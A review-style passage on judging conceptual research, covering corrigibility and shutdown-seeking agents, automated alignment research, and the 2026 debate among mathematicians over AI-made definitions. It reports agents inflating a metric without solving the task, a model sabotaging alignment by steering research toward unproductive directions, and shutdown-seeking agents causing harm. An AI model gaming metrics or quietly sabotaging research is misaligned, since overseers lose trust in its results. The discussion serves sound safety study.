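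In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends the more radical change of making shutdown the agent's goal, which deliberately gives up the third requirement. The appeal is that an agent that escaped human control would shut itself down instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had worried that an agent with a strong incentive to be shut down might cause harm to make people press the shutdown button, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it seems.

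Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that the eventual theory of corrigibility would look nothing like theirs. Their definition failed, but the paper was still fruitful because it gave other researchers a small problem where they could see exactly how a proposal goes wrong.

### Carlsmith: how can people evaluate conceptual work?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they check whether a number, such as a benchmark score, has gone up. In what he calls "normal science", they can run experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as attempts to define agency or overall arguments that a system is safe, they can only think about the work and argue about it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this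 sense because physicists could test its predictions.

By this standard, the theorems in *Corrigibility* are normal science and the choice of requirements is conceptual.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, since people have a good record of evaluating experiments. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people have a much weaker record in subjects such as philosophy and forecasting, and alignment researchers disagree about which of their own field's work is good. He suggests several ways to find out whether AI assistance helps people to evaluate such work:

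- Keep recent results out of a model's training data, and see whether people from outside the specialty can reproduce them with the model's help.
- Use narrow philosophical questions on which experts mostly agree about which arguments are good.
- Put subtle mistakes into arguments and see whether people find more of them with assistance.
- Have models forecast events that happened after their training data ends.
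- Simulate a small society and have models predict what will happen in it.

People can also study the system that produced the work. If a model trained on easy problems does well on harder ones that people can still check, this is some evidence about how it will do on problems they can't check.

These tests would be useful, but most of them need a known answer or a mistake that people agree on. Utility indifference would be hard to test this way because the argument for it contained no false step.

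Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to improve these methods of evaluation. He suspects that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without first doing a lot of physics. Someone would still have to judge from the combined experimental results whether that system is safe, which he accepts is partly conceptual work.

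In a comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a reader argues that developers can ultimately judge research on AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and can usually recover from a failure. Judging alignment, by contrast, depends on human opinion, which may be wrong, and a failure may be permanent. If the reader is right, alignment research could be harder to automate, however much effort people put into it.

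### Wentworth: concepts that survive pressure

John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Why Agent Foundations?* that the right formal concepts could remove much of this dependence on opinion. He starts from *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people or machines try hard to optimise it. He thinks researchers can avoid this by finding a concept's "True Name", his term for a mathematical definition that keeps working under such pressure. He wants such definitions for goals, optimisation and perhaps corrigibility.

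His example is a device that might leak secrets by radio. An engineer could require zero *correlation* between the secret and the leaked signal. But suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device leaks its square. The correlation is zero, because −1 and 1 cancel out, yet anyone who receives a 0 knows the secret. A better requirement is zero *mutual information*, which for a secret X and a signal Y is

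I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values that can occur. In this example it is about 0.92 bits, so the device fails. When it is exactly zero, nobody can learn anything about the secret from that signal, however clever they are.

Wentworth's test for a True Name is to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. Turing's definition of computability does well on this test. Utility indifference fails it, because people expect a corrigible agent to keep its machinery under control, and an agent can satisfy utility indifference without doing so.

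A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* asks whether one successful example shows much, and suggests looking at a range of cases. Engineers also manage without perfect definitions by allowing for a realistic amount of error. Wentworth agrees that people sometimes succeed before they have the theory, as with some unbreakable codes, but points out that they also made disastrous mistakes by trusting codes that could be broken. Even security defined by mutual information covers only the signals someone thought to include, so a device with no radio leak might still reveal its secret through its power supply.

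### What have AI alignment researchers been scored on?

A contrasting view is that experiments can mostly determine which research directions are fruitful. Wen and colleagues, whose Claude agents found better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher, say that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations. They also doubt that AI researchers need taste, since trying many different directions may work just as well if a direction is measured only by its results.

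Wen and colleagues' agents had a single number to improve, the share of the performance gap recovered, and sometimes raised it without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, for example, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them ignore the weak teacher. When the researchers moved two promising methods from chat data to new tasks, one worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other only on mathematics.

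In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the broader task of inventing ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to larger models.

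For seven of the ten behaviours, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because they could test and revise about 150 methods per behaviour, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after submitting them. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

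This supports the view that AI systems can do useful alignment research without human taste, at least when the target is measurable. But people had chosen the targets. Chen and colleagues had already defined deception as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false, and had picked benchmarks to measure it, so the agents didn't have to work out what deception is. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

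Nobody judged a new concept in either experiment. The proposals that Baig and colleagues asked models to compare were also for experiments. The closest thing to a test of conceptual work is the set of benchmarks in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). In the main one, models rate the quality of 1,461 arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk. Epoch AI explains that the score is the correlation between a model's ratings and those of experts, multiplied by 100. The other two benchmarks test whether a model's opinions are consistent and whether it can answer questions about decision theory.

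The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 overall in August 2026. Cooper and colleagues estimate the highest achievable score at about 91, because expert ratings are noisy. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, so models may soon judge arguments about as well as these experts do. However, Cooper personally rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly reflects agreement with one researcher. The benchmark also tests whether models can judge an objection to a position, which is easier than judging whether a new definition will be useful. A model could recognise the coin example as a strong objection to utility indifference without being able to think of the example itself or propose something better than utility indifference.

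### Unproductive research without errors

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI-made alignment research could mislead people even if no AI system is trying to. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Separate results may also share a weakness. Suppose ten papers each have a 10 percent chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in 10 billion. If the only risk is that they share a bad definition, the chance is still 10 percent.

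Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute list choosing research directions among the tasks that people supervise badly. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Science usually recovers from such mistakes because people can keep testing. Alignment researchers may not have that chance if the decisive test is the release of a dangerous system.

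A model could do harm by favouring unproductive directions, whether through poor judgement or on purpose. A reviewer looking for errors might find none, because every theorem could be correct and every experiment repeatable. It would also be hard to tell poor judgement from sabotage, since human researchers often pursue ideas that lead nowhere. In pure mathematics, the main harm would be wasted effort, but in AI safety, people might also mistake a large body of sound but irrelevant work for evidence that a system is safe.

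## Who should decide which mathematics is worth having?

Every test of a new definition depends on somebody's choices, such as which proofs are worth shortening and which theorems matter most. In 2026 mathematicians argued publicly about what these choices should aim at and who should make them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, appeared in June. In September Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Several colleagues soon explained why they disagreed.

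### Facts and aims

The debate mixes a question of fact with a question about aims. The factual question is whether a definition will serve a given aim, such as shortening proofs or helping people understand primes. A machine might come to predict this better than any person, but better predictions don't settle which aims mathematics should have. A doctor may know far better than a patient which treatment is likely to add two years of life, but the patient decides whether those years are worth the side effects.

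*AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) makes up a concept to show how hard it is to judge whether a concept is worth having. A "Goedecke set" contains the whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime. Unlike Lipton's special primes, it has plenty of members, but membership depends on how we write numbers. Twelve belongs because 1 + 2 = 3, but in base 9 we would write it as 13, and 1 + 3 = 4, which isn't prime. Whatever anyone's taste, this dependence is a good reason to expect the concept to reveal little about the numbers themselves. Somebody might still enjoy it as a source of puzzles, and no fact would prove them wrong.

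Bessis thought that one of his definitions was entirely new, then discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in algebraic K-theory, a distant branch of mathematics. Two groups working on different problems had arrived at the same structure. This is some evidence that the structure's usefulness is partly a matter of fact and not just one person's preference, though both groups were human mathematicians with similar training.

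Mathematicians have long disagreed about whether they invent concepts or discover them. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik, Sahai and Xue, 2026) connects that dispute with what gives mathematical work its value. Settling the dispute would not determine what mathematicians should aim for. Even if every possible concept already exists, including the Goedecke set, people still have to choose which ones to study.

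### The medallists and Bessis: a proxy that stopped working

The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, sometimes until students could read it in a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The medallists warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground".

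Bessis explains that the proxy worked because proving theorems is so hard for people that they could rarely solve a big problem without first building new concepts. He used one of his own definitions to settle a well-known conjecture about reflection groups, and settling it made his reputation. Under what he calls the "honor code" of mathematicians, definitions earn no credit. This didn't matter much while the same person usually produced both the definitions and the theorems.

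He also describes how a correct proof can do damage. Contributors to Mathlib were several years into a project to formalize Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing when a company, Math Inc, used AI to finish first. Its proof was about 200,000 lines long and contained no definitions that others could easily reuse. Someone still had to write those definitions, but could no longer get credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert in formal mathematics, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less shiny projects.

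One reply is that mathematicians created this problem themselves. A petition warned that people working on the same results as a language model might be "forced to abruptly abort" their projects. Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, asks who would force them. Nobody stops a mathematician from finishing a proof that offers new insight, but a profession that mainly rewards being first gives them little reason to. Levent Doğan similarly notes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that universities count papers and journals compete for results. Both are right about the cause, but this makes the medallists' conclusion more urgent, because the proxy is broken even though mathematicians chose it.

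Doğan also asks why AI should become excellent at proving theorems and stay poor at everything else. The medallists' position doesn't depend on this assumption. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, imagines a machine that has good taste, asks fundamental questions and explains its answers beautifully. Such a machine still wouldn't produce human understanding by itself, because people would have to study what it wrote. So the medallists could accept that a machine is the better judge of what is fruitful and still hold their position as a claim about aims. Bessis does expect machines to surpass people eventually at every kind of mathematical creativity.

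### Gowers: two temperaments

Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who value concepts as a means of solving problems to those who value problems as a means to conceptual understanding. He worries that the declaration tells everyone at the problem-solving end, himself included, that their temperament is wrong.

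His own first serious problem was Fermat's Last Theorem, at about the age of 11. He listed the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 and took the differences between neighbours, hoping to see why none of the differences was a cube. They are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Their differences are 12, 18 and 24, and the differences between those are all 6. He found that repeating this with nth powers always ends in a constant, n! (3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for cubes). This didn't help him prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials much better.

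Gowers says the story also supports the medallists, because he learned from a problem he didn't solve. But he would not have found the pattern if he hadn't wanted to solve the problem. Peter Scholze, who signed the declaration, has made a similar point about definitions, which Bessis quotes him as caring about most. One definition took two or three years to get right after he had found a name for it. Scholze thinks that nobody can find the right definitions "by pure thought", because you first have to find the problems that need a new concept.

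The medallists could answer that what motivates individuals doesn't determine what a whole discipline is for. Society benefited from competitive problem-solvers partly because they left ideas behind, and an AI system may not do that. Gowers himself suspects that most of the signatories are worried about collective understanding. His argument still gives a good reason not to use a single score for fruitfulness, because a theory-builder and a problem-solver could have rated groupoids very differently without either being wrong.

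### Braverman and Nguyen: can the standards change?

*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that because all true theorems are equally true, a theorem's importance has to come from the value people assign to it. Braverman accepts that mathematicians who stress understanding just as machines start proving theorems are moving the goalposts, but he considers this part of their job. If someone invented a way to make gold, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating when they lowered its price. AI can help people explore and evaluate mathematics, he argues, but it "cannot decide what matters to *us*".

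This is convincing about aims but less so about fruitfulness, as the gold example shows. If gold became cheap, it would still conduct electricity as well as before. Similarly, mathematicians could decide to admire special primes, but 3 would still be the only one.

People may also choose standards that protect their own jobs. Litt warns against rewarding whatever AI is currently bad at, because universities change more slowly than models improve. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved so that people can keep working in a familiar way. Braverman agrees that the aim is not to stay ahead of machines, but adds that a community can judge mathematics credibly only if many of its members are actively doing it.

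Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind whose reply appears alongside Doğan's, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". What counts as understanding has changed before, from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs. The proof classifying the finite simple groups was too long for any one person to absorb fully, and mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't digested. Nguyen compares celebrated problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great skill and which satellites now do for everyone.

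The comparison works well for mathematics that people use as a tool. A navigator wants to know where the ship is and doesn't need to understand the satellites. But someone who asks why the Riemann hypothesis is true wants an explanation, and a verified "yes" doesn't provide one. Nguyen accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but also calls understanding a luxury in some sense. Past changes in standards show that today's experts may be poor judges of what their successors will understand, but not that every further change would be an improvement.

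### Rewarding judgement, and who gets to exercise it

Etingof and Gerovitch want to replace an "ownership culture", based on priority and publication records, with one that rewards judgement, vision and care for shared knowledge. Counting theorems could not measure all four of the functions they list for mathematics, which are discovering truths, contributing to human culture, providing tools and training people to think.

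Ownership of a theorem was hard to fake. As Bessis concedes, rewarding theorems helped protect mathematics from favouritism, because everyone could agree on who had proved what. Good judgement is much easier to confuse with confidence or good connections. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) suggests rewarding "motivated explanations", which are a little easier to check than judgement. A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after showing the problem that calls for it, whereas a proof can open with one. It also explains why a theorem is the right one to pose. A reader can check whether it makes clear where each new idea came from. A supervisor could require such explanations for AI-made definitions, although a fluent system could invent a convincing motive afterwards.

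Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may become better than people at formulating and prioritising questions. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, expects that finding promising questions will remain essential work for human experts. These views conflict only on the factual question of whether human experts will still be needed to find promising questions. Even if AI does become better at this, somebody has to say what the questions are for.

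The Leiden Declaration is more concerned with who has power over that choice. It warns that people may come to prioritise questions because they suit automated methods, over those that experts would choose for their deeper significance. The year's results make this fear reasonable, since the companies that build the systems also choose many of the targets. But experts, too, have always preferred questions that suit their own methods. The declaration also appeals to "shared standards of depth, difficulty, and significance", while Litt thinks it is now clear that mathematicians have no consensus on their goals. Experiments on mathematical taste suggest that the standards are shared for extreme cases but much less for the rest.

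Gowers has not endorsed the Leiden Declaration. According to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, he objects to its rule that credit must stay with humans. Whoever gets the credit, a supervisor needs a record of which system proposed which definition to find out whose proposals turned out well. The declaration's rule that authors disclose their tools would help.

None of these writers sets out a way to rate AI-made definitions, so the last column below is an inference from their views:

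| | Could a machine judge fruitfulness better than people? | Who sets the aims? | Whose ratings to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medallists | Their argument doesn't depend on it | Mathematicians, with understanding as the main aim | People who have tried to learn and use the idea |
| Gowers | Perhaps soon | Mathematicians, who rightly differ | Problem-solvers and theory-builders, kept separate |
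| Braverman | It can help to evaluate | The mathematical community | People who actively do mathematics |
| Nguyen | Not stated, but machines will find useful truths that people don't understand | People, by standards that keep changing | Users of the results as well as experts |
| Etingof and Gerovitch | Possibly, in time | Mathematicians, with society's needs in view | Teachers and users as well as researchers |
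| Leiden Declaration | Not stated | Mathematicians, free from commercial pressure | Experts independent of the system's developer |
| Bessis | Eventually | People who want to understand the world | People who build and explain concepts |

### When may a model overrule people?

A model's judgment may override people's on facts, once it has proved trustworthy on them, but not on aims. This rule is hard to apply to a judgment such as "A is the better definition", which depends on both.

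Suppose definition A would shorten 40 of 200 existing proofs, but only 2 of 10 mathematicians can use it after a day's teaching. Definition B would shorten 15 proofs, and 8 of the 10 can use it. A model might predict all four numbers better than a panel of experts. If trials keep confirming its predictions, the supervisor should prefer them to the experts' guesses. But the choice between A and B also depends on how much human understanding is worth. If each shortened proof counts as 1 point and each person who can use the definition counts as w points, A scores 40 + 2w and B scores 15 + 8w, so B wins when w is more than about 4.2. People should choose w, but if a model only recommends A, its recommendation already depends on a value of w that they didn't choose. A supervisor should therefore ask for the separate predictions rather than an overall score.

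People don't always know their aims in advance, however. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, contrasts a "checklist" view of progress, in which mathematicians work through a list of major problems, with an open-ended view, in which human purposes are also open to negotiation. For example, mathematicians began by defending Euler's formula against counterexamples, but their successors wanted a theory of surfaces. A model might correctly predict that number theorists would come to value a concept they now dismiss. That prediction is a factual claim, which a supervisor can test by giving a few number theorists time to work with the concept.

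### When a community's taste is narrow

In 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel, a leading number theorist, complained to a colleague that Serge Lang's book *Diophantine Geometry* had disfigured his work. He compared Lang to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden and feared that "senseless abstraction" would destroy mathematics before the end of the century. Avigad (2026) reproduces the letter in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* Lang's style belonged to a tradition begun by Dedekind, which had met fierce resistance in Dedekind's time.

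Siegel's letter wrongly predicted that abstraction would kill mathematics. Mathematics survived, and number theorists did a great deal with abstract methods. His preference for the simplicity of Gauss and Lagrange wasn't a mistake of that kind, and some mathematicians still share it. A supervisor would have rejected useful ideas by asking only people like Siegel, and might have undervalued explicit calculation by asking only Lang's admirers.

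This problem most affects views, such as Braverman's, that let the mathematical community decide, and training a model on the community's past preferences won't solve it. Gowers's spectrum suggests that it would be better to choose raters who want different things and to keep their disagreements visible.

If one of 12 raters gives a definition 10 out of 10 and the others give it 2, its average is about 2.7, and it will probably lose to a definition that everyone rates 4. A supervisor who can study 60 definitions could choose 48 by average rating and let each rater choose one more alone. An unpopular idea would then have a chance if one rater saw a use for it, and only a fifth of the places would be set aside for these choices. Raters should write down what they expect their choice to achieve, so that others can later check the prediction without sharing their taste.

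Choosing people from outside the field also helps, especially in some subjects. Number theorists can reasonably set most of the aims of number theory. But a definition of safe behaviour for AI affects people who will never read it, so AI researchers shouldn't be the only ones to decide what it ought to protect, though they can judge whether a system satisfies it.
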